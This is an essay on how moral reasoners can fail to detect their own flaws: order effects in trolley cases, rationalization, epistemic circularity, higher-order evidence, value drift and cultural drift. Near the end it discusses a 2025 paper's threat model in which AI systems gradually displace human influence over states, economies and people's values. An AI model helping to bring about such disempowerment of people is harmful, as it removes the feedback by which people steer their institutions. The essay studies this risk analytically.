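Anyone can consistently accept two of these principles, but not all three. If Equivalence is true, diverting the boxcar and pushing the man are either both right or both wrong. Suppose also that Anna and Ben agree on how convincing the arguments are, and both would give Diversion 8 out of 10, Use 9 and Equivalence 6. Each adopts any principle that fits the ones they already have, and from then on treats it as settled.

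Anna hears Diversion, then Equivalence, then Use. She accepts the first two and infers that it is right to push the man, so she dismisses Use as squeamishness. Ben hears Use, then Equivalence, then Diversion. He accepts the first two, infers that it is wrong even to divert the boxcar, and dismisses Diversion as cold arithmetic. Each now has a coherent view and an answer to the argument they rejected. If a flood threatened a village, Anna would divert the water towards a lone farmhouse, and Ben would not.

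Anna has rejected the argument she would have found most convincing, only because she heard it last. If she and Ben had waited until they had heard all three, they could both have dropped Equivalence, the weakest, and agreed that pushing is worse than diverting. Under their rule the last argument always loses, so only two of the six possible orders lead to that view, the two in which Equivalence comes last.

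Waiting only partly solves the problem, because there is always another argument to hear and people have to act in the meantime. But Anna could have acted on a principle without treating it as settled. Real people are also less rigid than Anna and Ben. The participants who read Push first moved in Ben's direction when they judged Switch, but by only one point on average.

### Reasons invented afterwards

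Anna's arguments came before her conclusions, but the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that moral reasoning usually works the other way round. People quickly feel that something is right or wrong, then look for reasons to support that feeling, as a lawyer does for a client. In one of Haidt's examples, a brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and come to no harm. Many people who hear the story say at once that this was wrong. They mention the risk of birth defects or emotional damage, remember that the story rules these out, and still say it was wrong, even when they can't say why.

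These people may have had better reasons than they seemed to. They may object to the risk that the brother and sister took, just as playing Russian roulette is foolish even for someone who survives. Reasoning can also shape later feelings, as when someone gives up meat because of an argument and after a few years finds its smell disgusting. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene found in 2012 that people judged the brother and sister less harshly after reading a strong argument in their defence, provided they had time to think about it. Haidt never claimed that reasoning is useless, and thought it had most effect when people argued with one another.

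Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first experiment suggested that philosophers also find principles to suit judgements they have already made. After presenting the cases, they asked the philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. The doctrine would explain why pushing the man is worse than diverting the boxcar. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62 per cent of the philosophers who had read Switch first accepted the doctrine, but only 46 per cent of those who had read Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases influenced them in the same direction, the gap widened to 70 against 28 per cent. Schwitzgebel concludes that in cases like these, philosophical skill lies more in finding principles to justify one's judgements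 than in applying principles consistently.

One commenter on Schwitzgebel's post objected that finding principles to fit one's judgements is a respectable way to do ethics, and it is half of what reflective equilibrium recommends. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way might be true. But the judgements behind it depended on something the philosophers themselves wouldn't accept as a reason.

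The 2015 experiment did not reproduce this result. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 59 per cent accepted the doctrine, against 62 per cent of those who read it second. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original, too few for a proper comparison. But the choice of cases did affect whether philosophers accepted another principle. Of those who had read Drop, 32 per cent said that it is better to harm someone face to face than less personally, against 22 per cent of those who had read Push. So there is good evidence that irrelevant details affect experts' judgements about cases, but only mixed evidence that they affect the principles experts accept.

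A Swedish experiment tested more directly whether people will invent reasons. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting The Veil of Morality*, used a trick paper survey. Corbyn's *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality* reports that 160 volunteers marked how far they agreed with 12 statements, some about general moral principles and others about issues in the news. When they turned back to their answers, two of the statements had changed to mean the opposite, but their marks were the same. The experimenters then asked them to explain their answers. About 69 per cent missed at least one of the two changes, and many argued well for the opposite of the views they had marked a few minutes earlier.

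Hall, in *How To Change the Opinion On Opinion Change*, says that political opinions can often be reversed in the same way, and proposes a large web-based project to study the effect. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* lists similar results for judgements of faces and for shopping, and adds that many people miss the switch even when experimenters account for participants' attention. Most of this work involves Hall and colleagues, though, and the studies of faces and shopping are not replications of the moral survey. Repeating that survey in other laboratories would provide better evidence.

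The volunteers may not have cared much about some of the 12 statements, and people who see their own mark on a page have a reason to think they meant it. Most would probably notice if their view on whether to torture children were reversed. But anyone who can argue fluently for an opinion they never gave should be cautious about treating fluency as a sign that their reasons led them to their opinion.

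### Doctrines that explain away criticism

Some people defend a whole doctrine by using it to explain away disagreement. Karl Popper complained that followers of Marx and Freud blamed disagreement on class interest or repression. Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* cites Ayn Rand's Objectivism and dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet Union, as examples of plausible-sounding philosophy that has led people astray.

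Simple probability shows how a rule like the creed's keeps a person from learning. Evidence should change someone's confidence in a doctrine only if its likelihood depends on whether the doctrine is true. Suppose the man is 80 per cent sure of his creed, which is odds of 4 to 1. He hears an objection so good that he would expect to meet one like it 90 per cent of the time if the creed were false, but only 30 per cent if it were true. He should divide his odds by three, which leaves him 57 per cent sure. A second, unrelated objection of the same strength should take him down to 31 per cent.

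Now suppose he thinks that corrupt people will always come up with clever objections, whether the creed is true or not. He then has no reason to move from 80 per cent, however many he hears. If the creed also includes a prophecy that the wicked will attack it, he may think such objections more likely if it is true, say 90 per cent likely if it is true and 60 per cent if it is false. Hearing two of them would then raise his confidence to 90 per cent. His arithmetic is correct throughout, but he misjudges how often good objections would turn up if the creed were true.

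It is hard to tell how many careful people fall for such rules, because the evidence comes mainly from the history of political and religious movements. A member who repeated the official answer to critics may have believed it or may only have been afraid.

### Moral talk as a status game

Fear of punishment is an extreme case of a more general social pressure. Dai claims in the same post that human morality is in practice a kind of status game that, in most places, "actively disvalues careful strategy and philosophy". If people gain standing by showing commitment to their group's values, someone who asks whether those values are right may look disloyal. A member of a campaign group may lose friends just for checking whether its main policy works. The other members learn to keep their doubts to themselves, and each may then mistake the others' silence for agreement.

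Dai offers no evidence for this claim, which is one item in a list of human flaws, but an experiment that Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000 supports part of it. People read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a dying boy and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even if he chose to save the boy. But when the choice was between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for taking a long time.

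People sometimes lose standing by thinking carefully about a moral question, especially when others believe a decent person wouldn't need to think about it. On other questions careful thought earns respect, and judges and philosophers can build careers on it. Dai's claim that people lose standing this way in most places is much broader, and remains a plausible guess.

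## Why is it hard for a flawed reasoner to find its own flaw?

When Schwitzgebel and Cushman told participants to reflect on the boxcar cases, this did not reduce the effect of the order in which the cases were presented, perhaps because participants were reflecting with the same judgement that the order had already influenced. Anyone who suspects a fault in their moral thinking is in a similar position. They may be using the faulty faculty to check itself, or the fault may have changed their values so that they now approve of it. A person can doubt their own opinions only so far before becoming incoherent, and someone who reasons badly may also be bad at recognizing good reasoning. Some of these obstacles are much more serious than others.

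### Checking a faculty with itself

Suppose a woman looks out of her window and comes to believe that there is a goldfinch outside. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that beliefs like hers are usually true. A neighbour could look, but would also be relying on sight. A camera could record the scene, but somebody would have to look at the photographs. An investigator might check a large sample of such beliefs, find 97 per cent of them true and conclude that the senses are reliable, but she would have used her senses to check every one.

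Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It is subtler than assuming the conclusion outright, because the investigator's premises are about goldfinches and trees, not the reliability of the senses. She takes that reliability for granted only in practice, by believing what she sees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* lists memory, introspection and reasoning among the other faculties that people can't check without relying on them. Moral judgement seems to belong on the list too. An investigator would need to use moral judgement to decide which answers are correct before she could find out how often someone's moral judgements are correct.

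Alston thinks the circularity is less of a problem than it appears. If seeing a tree in ordinary conditions is enough to justify the investigator's belief that it is there, she doesn't first have to show that her eyes are reliable. Her premises can then be justified and can support the conclusion that the senses are reliable. But she can't persuade someone who truly distrusts the senses, or justify every assumption she makes along the way. She can test any one assumption by relying on others, but not all of them at once.

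*Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting circular arguments has worse consequences than Alston realized. One worry is that a fortune-teller could use the same method, looking into her crystal ball to check whether its earlier pronouncements came true and seeing there that 97 per cent of them had. Alston could answer that her premises are worthless because looking into crystal balls doesn't justify anyone in believing anything, but she would never learn this by looking into the ball.

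With some rules of reasoning, even failures count as support for the rule. Someone who follows the counter-inductive rule expects that whatever has usually happened will not happen next time. He goes to bed every night expecting the sun not to rise, and he has been wrong ten thousand times. If he uses the rule to decide whether to keep using it, he will reason that it has nearly always failed and so will probably work tomorrow. Each new failure makes him more confident. A more realistic case is a father who beats his son to make him gentle and, when the boy hits a classmate, concludes that he hasn't beaten him enough.

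Ordinary induction supports itself too, since it has usually worked and people who use it therefore expect it to work again. The philosopher David Lewis examined this kind of self-support in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), where he called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. He applied the idea to a family of methods devised by Rudolf Carnap, each with a number, λ, that sets how slowly it learns from experience. If a coin has come up heads h times in n tosses, the method puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (h + λ/2) / (n + λ). After three heads in three tosses, the chance of another head is 100 per cent if λ = 0, 80 per cent if λ = 2, and about 51 per cent if λ = 100.

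Lewis found that, under certain assumptions, exactly one method in the family is immodest. But it is sometimes the method with λ = 0, which no reasonable person would adopt, so immodesty alone can't settle which method to use. Lewis wrote that "immodesty is too easy to come by" and concluded that the assumptions, including the measure of accuracy, needed another look.

A method has a more serious problem if it ranks a rival above itself. Lewis compares such a method to a consumer magazine that recommends a competing magazine and rates itself as not acceptable. A reader who trusted the magazine would have to follow its advice and stop trusting it. So we should reject a method that fails its own test, though even a terrible method may pass.

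Passing a test is better evidence for a method the more easily a bad method could have failed it. The senses could have failed in many ways. Sight and touch might have disagreed about where the table was, or people who relied on their eyes might have kept walking into walls. The counter-inductive rule can't fail its own test as long as its predictions keep coming out wrong. Many moral checks fall somewhere between these two cases. A person who checks her opinions about a war against one another could find a conflict, but she probably won't if she took them all from the same newspaper.

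### Values that approve of their own origin

A process of reflection is self-ratifying if it leads the people who go through it to endorse it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. She may well see it as a kind of brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she would think it had shown her a better way to live.

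Carlsmith argues that if a process leaves someone with values Y, she will use Y to judge that process, and will tend to think well of it because it set her on the path of pursuing Y. Since this could be true of a great many processes and almost any values, Carlsmith concludes that self-ratification comes too easily.

A person's later endorsement of a change in their values may be only weak evidence that the change was good. Suppose 95 per cent of people whose values have changed for the better are glad of the change, as are 90 per cent of people whose values have changed for the worse, and the rest regret it. If a friend who thought both kinds of change equally likely hears that someone is glad, she should raise her confidence that the change was good from 50 to only 51 per cent. If she hears instead that the person regrets the change, her confidence should fall to 33 per cent, because regret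 is twice as common in the second group as in the first.

How often people regret a change would differ from one process to another. Many smokers wish they had never started, because smoking gave them a craving without changing what they think of cravings. Since such regret is common, a smoker who really is glad to smoke provides at least some evidence that it suits him. The egoist novel changes the reader's standards along with her desires, so she loses the standards by which she would have regretted the change. The more a process damages someone's standards, the less her later approval shows that the change was good.

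None of this shows that the altruist shouldn't read the novel. People who have lost a racial prejudice are also glad they changed, and they too judge the change by values they didn't fully hold before. If she refused to read anything that might change her values, she would protect whatever errors she already has, much as the man with the creed does.

### How far people can doubt themselves

Suppose a woman is 90 per cent confident that capital punishment is wrong. She knows how confident she is, and she knows that she is mistaken only if capital punishment is not wrong, so she must put the chance that she is mistaken at 10 per cent. If she put it at 30 per cent, she would be only 70 per cent confident that capital punishment is wrong. However often she asks herself whether she might be mistaken, she will get the same answer.

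The limit applies to whole subjects as well as to single opinions. If the woman has 100 moral opinions and is 90 per cent confident of each, she should expect about ten of them to be false, though she can't say which ten. But she can't expect most of them to be false, because on a yes-or-no question people side with the answer they think more likely. They therefore give each of their opinions at least an even chance of being true, and can expect at most half of them to be false.

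Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, prove limits on how mistaken people can reasonably think they are about a subject. They distinguish unreliable faculties, which don't track the truth particularly well, from anti-reliable ones, which tend to give wrong answers. A person can coherently believe that their moral sense is hardly better than a coin toss, provided they aren't very confident in its answers, but they can't coherently keep accepting those answers while believing that most of them are wrong.

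According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Egan and Elga think that a man with evidence that he is usually wrong should revise his opinions and conclude that he *used to be* wrong most of the time. *Epistemic Self-Doubt* objects that if he applies that evidence only to his past self, he has no reason to change what he thinks now. This objection seems too strong, because his past self formed his present opinions, and he can treat them as he would those of a stranger with a very poor record.

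In the most awkward cases, changing one's mind doesn't help. Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* discusses Earl Conee's example of a machine that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state if and only if they are not. Somebody puts it on the head of a neurologist who has seen it work many times. If she believes her brain is in the state, she is wrong, and if she doesn't believe it, her brain is in the state. Conee thought she should suspend judgement. Roy Sorensen replied that a rational person who did so would notice that she didn't believe her brain was in the state, and would infer at once that it was. He thought she should refuse to accept that the machine works on her, no matter how good the evidence.

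This would be alarming advice for people with corrupted values, because it would give anyone who received proof that their moral sense was anti-reliable an excuse to reject it. But Sorensen allows people to think that they *might* be in such a condition, and moral cases are rarely like the machine. A man who learns that he is always too harsh on his daughter can become gentler, and doing so won't make gentleness wrong. Raleigh argues that refusing to accept the evidence won't always work, because sometimes there is no evidence to reject. Anyone can discover just by thinking that "I am not in this total mental state" is false whenever somebody believes it.

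Real people are not perfectly coherent, and Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that believing they are anti-experts can make them more rational. A man who believes he is always wrong about whom to trust may be slightly incoherent, but he will ask his sister for advice before lending anyone money.

### Using evidence of one's own unreliability

As long as the woman stays 90 per cent confident, she can give herself only a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken, but outside evidence can change how confident she is. That evidence may be about capital punishment or about her. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, points out that an updated weather forecast gives people a reason to change their expectations without suggesting that they reasoned badly before. Other evidence does suggest that someone has reasoned badly. In one of his examples, a doctor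 diagnoses an embolism, and a colleague then reminds her that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She has learned nothing about the patient, but she has good reason to check her work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a similar case with numbers. Aisha is flying a small plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her instrument readings make one answer 99 per cent likely, and she calculates that she has enough. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, which impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get them right only half the time.

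Many philosophers think Aisha should become much less confident, and 50 per cent seems about right. If she thought there was only a one in five chance that the thin air had affected her, and that affected pilots are right half the time, her confidence should be 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 89 per cent. In either case she treats her calculation like a reading from an instrument that may be faulty.

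To do this, she has to set her calculation aside while she decides how far to trust it. Philosophers call this requirement Independence. Without it, she could argue that her mind must be working well because the instruments show enough fuel and she concluded that there was enough. The man with the creed makes this mistake when he uses the creed to judge its critics.

Some philosophers, called steadfasters, think Aisha should dismiss the worry about hypoxia if she did the calculation correctly. Her instruments still support the same conclusion, and a colleague on the ground with the same readings should stay confident. If she reasons perfectly, the worry will only make her less accurate. Other philosophers, called level-splitters, think she should stay confident about the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports that confidence.

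Sophie Horowitz objects that a level-splitter could reason the doubt away. If Aisha kept finding herself in this situation and trusted her conclusion each time, she could count every conclusion as a success. Like the fortune-teller, she could then infer from her perfect record that thin air never affected her. A steadfaster avoids this absurd record but has no useful advice for the half of the pilots who are wrong, because they feel just as clear-headed as the others. Lowering one's confidence is a better policy for people who can't tell which half they are in, even though it makes the sound reasoners less confident in correct conclusions.

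Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that if evidence of unreliability can defeat any rule of reasoning, it can also defeat the rule that people should respond to such evidence. Adam Elga replies that people's most basic rules must be exempt, drawing on Lewis's argument that people can't keep trusting a method that recommends a rival. Christensen replies that people should keep following the rule even while they doubt it. On either view, checking has to stop somewhere, as Alston found. A formal system faces a related limit when it has to prove that its own successor will reason correctly.

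Accepting that one is unreliable also makes later corrections more effective. Egan and Elga consider a teacher with a failing memory who believes that a student's name is Sarah, and then overhears someone call her Kate. He may start out 99 per cent confident if he ignores his failing memory, but only 90 per cent if he allows for it. Suppose he would be 20 times as likely to hear "Kate" if her name were not Sarah. Hearing it should then lower his confidence from 99 per cent to 83, or from 90 per cent to 31, so he should stop believing that her name is Sarah only if he had allowed for his failing memory.

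Aisha knew how often pilots get their sums right because somebody had checked their answers, but there is no answer key for capital punishment. Even without one, inconsistent answers can sometimes put an upper limit on how reliable people are. In the disaster cases, the change of wording moved the philosophers' support for the risky programme from 32 to 79 per cent. If one programme really was better, and equal numbers read each wording, then at most 56 per cent of the choices were right. A philosopher who felt 90 per cent sure of her choice should have felt much less sure. The limit doesn't apply if both programmes were equally reasonable, but in that case she shouldn't have been 90 per cent sure that hers was better.

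### When the missing skill is the one needed to notice

Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed a simpler obstacle in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). Judging whether an argument is valid takes much the same skill as producing a valid one, so people who lack the skill also fail to notice that they lack it. Kruger and Dunning tested students at Cornell University on humour, grammar and logic. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but estimated that they were at the 62nd.

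Critics soon pointed out that a pattern like this could arise even if the unskilled were no worse than anyone else at judging themselves. If nobody had any idea how well they did and everyone guessed the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter would overrate themselves by about 48 points on average, because their average position is about the 12th percentile. The top quarter would underrate themselves by about 28. The graph would look very like Kruger and Dunning's, though the top quarter would know no more about their own performance than the bottom. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test scores, using methods designed to avoid this problem, and found hardly any sign that low scorers had less insight than the rest.

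But the criticism doesn't affect all the evidence for the idea. In Kruger and Dunning's last study, a short lesson in logic made students who had done badly on logic puzzles better at telling which of their earlier answers were wrong. In 2021 Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic tests with several thousand people. They found that much of the pattern would appear even if everyone were equally good at judging their own answers, but that an explanation in which low scorers were somewhat worse at this fitted the data better. So lacking a skill probably makes errors harder to notice, though by less than the famous graph suggests.

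Higher cognitive ability doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) studied the bias blind spot, which is people's tendency to see biases in others more readily than in themselves. They described well-known errors of judgement to students and asked how prone the students and other people were to each. The students generally rated themselves less prone than others, and those with higher cognitive ability showed the same blind spot or, if anything, a slightly larger one. A clever student might have been right to think herself less biased than average, so a gap between the two ratings doesn't prove that any one person was wrong. But students without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors.

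The last finding is consistent with how people respond when they learn that they overrate themselves. Elga's *On overrating oneself... and knowing it* (2003) notes that most people think they are friendlier, better leaders and better drivers than they are. Once they hear about this bias, they should lower their opinion of themselves, but they don't. They seem to accept the higher-order evidence about people in general but fail to apply it to themselves.

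These are mostly tests of logic, grammar and self-image, and there is no agreed test of moral skill. The nearest evidence concerns moral conduct. In a study published in 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked Cornell students whether they would buy a flower at an upcoming charity sale. About 83 per cent expected to buy one, but the students predicted that only 56 per cent of their peers would. When the sale took place, 43 per cent did. The students predicted their peers' behaviour much more accurately than their own, which suggests that their peers would also have predicted the students' behaviour better than the students did themselves.

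### The arithmetic of shared flaws

Reflective people often try to guard against mistakes by checking their conclusions more than once. Whether this works depends on how many of their mistakes come from a flaw that also affects the checking.

Suppose a woman has reached 100 moral conclusions, 10 of them wrong, and each time she reviews them she catches 90 per cent of the errors she can see. If she can see all of them, 1 error remains after one review and 0.1, on average, after two, and with more reviews she can get as close to zero as she likes.

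Now suppose that 3 of the 10 errors come from a flaw that also affects her reviews. Perhaps she gives no weight to the interests of people who can't speak for themselves, either when she forms her conclusions or when she reviews them. She can then find only the other 7 errors. One review leaves 0.7 of those, for a total of 3.7, and a second brings the total to 3.07. After n reviews, 3 + 7 × 0.1ⁿ errors remain, so the total never falls below 3.

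She won't notice the shared flaw from the results of her reviews. If she could see every error, her first review would find 9 and her second 0.9. With the flaw, she finds 6.3 and then 0.63. In both cases the second review finds a tenth as many errors as the first, so she can reasonably infer that only 0.07 errors remain, when 3.07 actually do. Reviewing more carefully will make her more confident in the 3 errors she can't see.

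A much less careful outsider could help her more than her own further reviews would. Someone who was able to notice any of the remaining errors, but caught only half of them, would reduce the total from 3.07 to about 1.5, which she couldn't do in a thousand reviews. The outsider must not share her flaw, so a colleague from the same school of thought may be no use, and finding a suitable person is a practical problem. She would also have to believe the outsider, whose objections will look like mistakes to her.

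The model assumes, in her favor, that reviewing never does harm. If the shared flaw also led her to overturn one sound conclusion in every hundred, each review would add nearly one new error that she couldn't see. After the second review, she would be adding more errors than she corrected. Nobody knows how large the shared part is in anyone's actual moral thinking, and the figure of 3 is only an illustration.

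### Repairing the boat at sea

People plainly do find faults in their own thinking, so these arguments cannot show that it is impossible. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, without ever bringing it into dry dock. They can replace any plank while they stand on others. In the same way, someone whose moral thinking is partly damaged can use the undamaged parts to repair it. Alston likewise thinks that people can test any one assumption while relying on the rest.

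To correct a flaw in their reasoning, a person needs some part of their thinking that the flaw hasn't affected. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is theft, and sets out to turn him in. He can't do it, because he has grown fond of Jim. That affection came from weeks together on a raft, so it didn't share the flaw in the principles Huck had learned from a slave-owning society. If he had also learned to feel nothing for slaves, he would have turned Jim in.

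The undamaged part must also conflict with the damaged part in a way the person can notice, and even that may not be enough. Huck notices the conflict and does the right thing, but he concludes that he is wicked and never questions the principle. Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), compares him with Heinrich Himmler, who admitted that the mass murder of Jews was hard on the men who carried it out and praised them for enduring it. Himmler had noticed the same kind of conflict between sympathy and principle, and he decided that sympathy was at fault. Each could have made his views coherent by giving up either the sympathy or the principle, so the need for coherence couldn't settle which one was wrong.

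Outside feedback can often show which part is at fault. If an engineer uses a bad formula, her bridge sags, whatever she thinks of the formula. Alston notes that people who trust their senses can predict events, control them to some extent, and agree with others who have looked independently. These successes would be very hard to explain if the senses were badly wrong, although using them to defend the senses is still circular, since we observe them through the senses.

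Ethics has fewer successes of this kind. If moral truths are independent of people, a mistake about them causes no visible failure like a sagging bridge. If values depend on the valuer, the closest thing to feedback is how a person later feels about her choices, and a self-ratifying process will have changed those feelings too. The harm from a moral mistake also tends to fall on someone other than the person who makes it. An Athenian slave owner could live comfortably with his opinions all his life because he didn't need to listen to the people who suffered from them.

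The factual parts of moral views are easier to correct than the moral parts. A father who beats his son to make him gentle could compare him with boys whose fathers don't beat them, and might discover that beating makes boys more violent. But he couldn't learn from this comparison whether beating his son would be wrong if it did make him gentle.

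## When does a change of values count as damage, and can it be prevented?

People's values change over their lives, and most of the changes do no harm. After ten years of heavy caseloads, a public defence lawyer cares mainly about closing files. A colleague started with the same ideals but now cares less about winning acquittals and more about getting clients into drug treatment, because she has seen what happens to those who go without it. Neither woman planned to change, but only the first seems to have lost something. That lawyer may disagree, because she now judges her work by how many files she closes.

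### Learning, growth and drift

The colleague has learned. Her new priority rests on facts she would have thought relevant on her first day, so even then she could have followed the reasons for it and might well have accepted them.

Other changes are harder to judge beforehand, because people can't fully understand some values until they hold them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Paul's main example is having a first child. Another is an imagined choice about becoming a vampire, in which a person's friends who have already become vampires all love it but say no human could understand why. The person can't imagine life as a vampire well enough to compare it with staying human, and their present preferences may not survive the change. Paul suggests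 that people facing such choices ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

Several philosophers have replied that people can choose parenthood sensibly without imagining it, because they can find out how people like them have fared as parents. This seems right about many choices, but it helps less with the choice to become a vampire. If the bite changes people's standards along with their tastes, they will be glad of it whether or not it was good for them.

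In 2006, Edna Ullmann-Margalit told a true story about a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who were parents. He had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. It would be odd to call this damage, because he also gained a child to love, and he could hardly have known beforehand what that would be worth to him. Growth like this often includes some changes the person would once have disliked.

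People can also come to want less simply because they have less. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls such preferences adaptive, and his example is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Preferences learned from experience are harder to reverse. If the grapes fell at the fox's feet, he would probably eat them, whereas someone who has lived in both a village and a city and prefers the city will still prefer it after moving back to the village. Elster also distinguishes adaptive preferences from deliberate self-discipline, as when a Stoic trains himself to want only what he can get.

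Amartya Sen gives an example of how far adaptation can go. In a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. There is no reason to think the widows were so much healthier. They had probably learned not to expect good health, or not to think their own health worth mentioning.

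Elster's contrast suggests a test for the lawyer, which is to halve her caseload. If she began visiting her clients again, her indifference was probably an adaptation to overwork. If she still didn't visit them, that wouldn't show she had learned something, because indifference that has lasted ten years may be as hard to reverse as knowledge.

Some value drift is an improvement. Suppose a man whose parents taught him to despise Catholics moves next door to a Catholic family, and after ten years of shared barbecues he can't remember what he had against them. He didn't choose this change, and his younger self would have been appalled by it. He differs from the lawyer mostly in what caused the change. His prejudice faded because he got to know the people it was about, whereas she stopped caring about her clients because she had no time to get to know them. Exhaustion would have worn down a bad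 value just as easily as a good one, so losing a value that way isn't evidence that the value was wrong.

People also tend not to expect such changes. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported in 2013 on studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people said their personalities, values and tastes had changed more over the past ten years than they expected them to change over the next ten. They may have exaggerated their past changes, but if they were underestimating future ones, they would see little reason to guard against them.

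### Why the past looks like progress

Even if morals had changed at random, people would look back and see a trend towards their own values. Suppose a society has answers to 100 yes-or-no moral questions and, in each generation, reverses 10 of them chosen at random. On average, people alive today will agree with their parents on 90 questions, with their grandparents on 82, with people five generations back on 66, and with people ten generations back on 55, which is hardly better than chance. This will look to them like long progress towards the truth, ending with their own answers. People five generations from now will see a similar trend towards their own answers, and will agree with today's on only 66 questions.

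People have sometimes changed their moral views for good reasons. Opponents of slavery in Britain and America appealed to religious principles that many slave owners already professed, and former slaves published accounts of their lives that refuted comfortable beliefs about what slavery was like. A slave owner who changed his mind for these reasons had learned something by his own standards. So we have good evidence that some moral change has been progress, but it comes from how people changed their minds, not from their descendants' approval.

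### Drift in a whole society

The economist Robin Hanson judges cultures by whether their habits help them survive and spread, a standard that doesn't depend on present approval. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that by this standard modern culture has been drifting off course for more than a century. He compares a culture to a car whose driver reacts slowly. The driver can stay on a straight road at low speed, but will crash if the car goes faster or the road starts to twist. Natural selection has kept cultures on course, but it works only if there are many different cultures and bad ones die out faster than new mistakes appear.

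Hanson says that three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, in a world that changed slowly. War, famine or disease soon destroyed any culture that adopted harmful customs, and its neighbours took over the land. Since then, a few hundred national cultures have replaced the peasant ones and largely merged into a single world elite culture. Cultures now hardly ever die, the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change customs for reasons that have little to do with survival. Some of the resulting drift is random, and some may be a return to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity and less religion, self-control and war. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson adds that modern norms are often abstract, and people have to infer them from what others do. A child can copy a ban on pork exactly,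 but two children learning to "respect other people's choices" may learn different rules.

Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. He expects the world's population to peak and then shrink, innovation to stop, and insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to become dominant within a few centuries. The arithmetic works if these groups keep growing quickly. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America. If their number doubled every 20 years, there would be about 13 billion in 300 years, but if it doubled every 40 years, there would be about 72 million.

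*Considerations on Cultural Drift* is sympathetic to Hanson but doubts his forecast about innovation. Charles Jones, whose economic model Hanson relies on, said that its results were not a forecast, and the anthropologist Robert Boyd thinks that universities and laboratories have made discovery much less dependent on population size. Hanson accepts that machines could keep innovation going if human-level AI became cheap soon enough, and this looks much more likely in 2026 than he supposed.

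*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a deeper objection, which is that it is unclear for whom drift is a problem. If the Amish replace modern liberals, selection will have worked as it should. Hanson's regrets about this, such as the loss of liberal values, are those of someone inside the culture that would disappear. Hanson's reply is that people who want their descendants to achieve anything need those descendants to exist. This gives people a reason to keep their culture fit enough to survive, whatever else they value, but it doesn't make fitness a moral standard. Many of the cultures that did well three hundred years ago did so partly by conquering and enslaving their neighbours.

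Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about losing a different safeguard. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't run without people's work. Even the cruellest regimes needed farmers, clerks and soldiers, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. If AI systems could do nearly all of this work, a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and might use AI to influence what they believed and valued. Companies would also use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more people, so attempts to protect human influence in one area would meet pressure from the others.

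Kulveit and colleagues claim that institutions could drift away from what people want, whatever that is. They do not assume that present institutions are just. What people want may also drift if AI systems come to produce most of the stories, arguments and companionship from which people learn their values.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People also interpret what happens to them, form movements and fight back, and some resist a change just because they feel someone is pushing it on them. People who expect AI to take over may start a serious conflict long before it could, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail. Jedlička is surely right that a smooth slide without opposition is unlikely. But resistance depends on people still minding what they are losing. Workers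 will notice at once if they lose their wages, but people may find nothing to resist if their values have changed along with their institutions.

### Gandhi and the murder pill

In a thought experiment from LessWrong, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses it, even for a million dollars, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that they would if he took it. He would enjoy the killing afterwards, but that doesn't change his decision.

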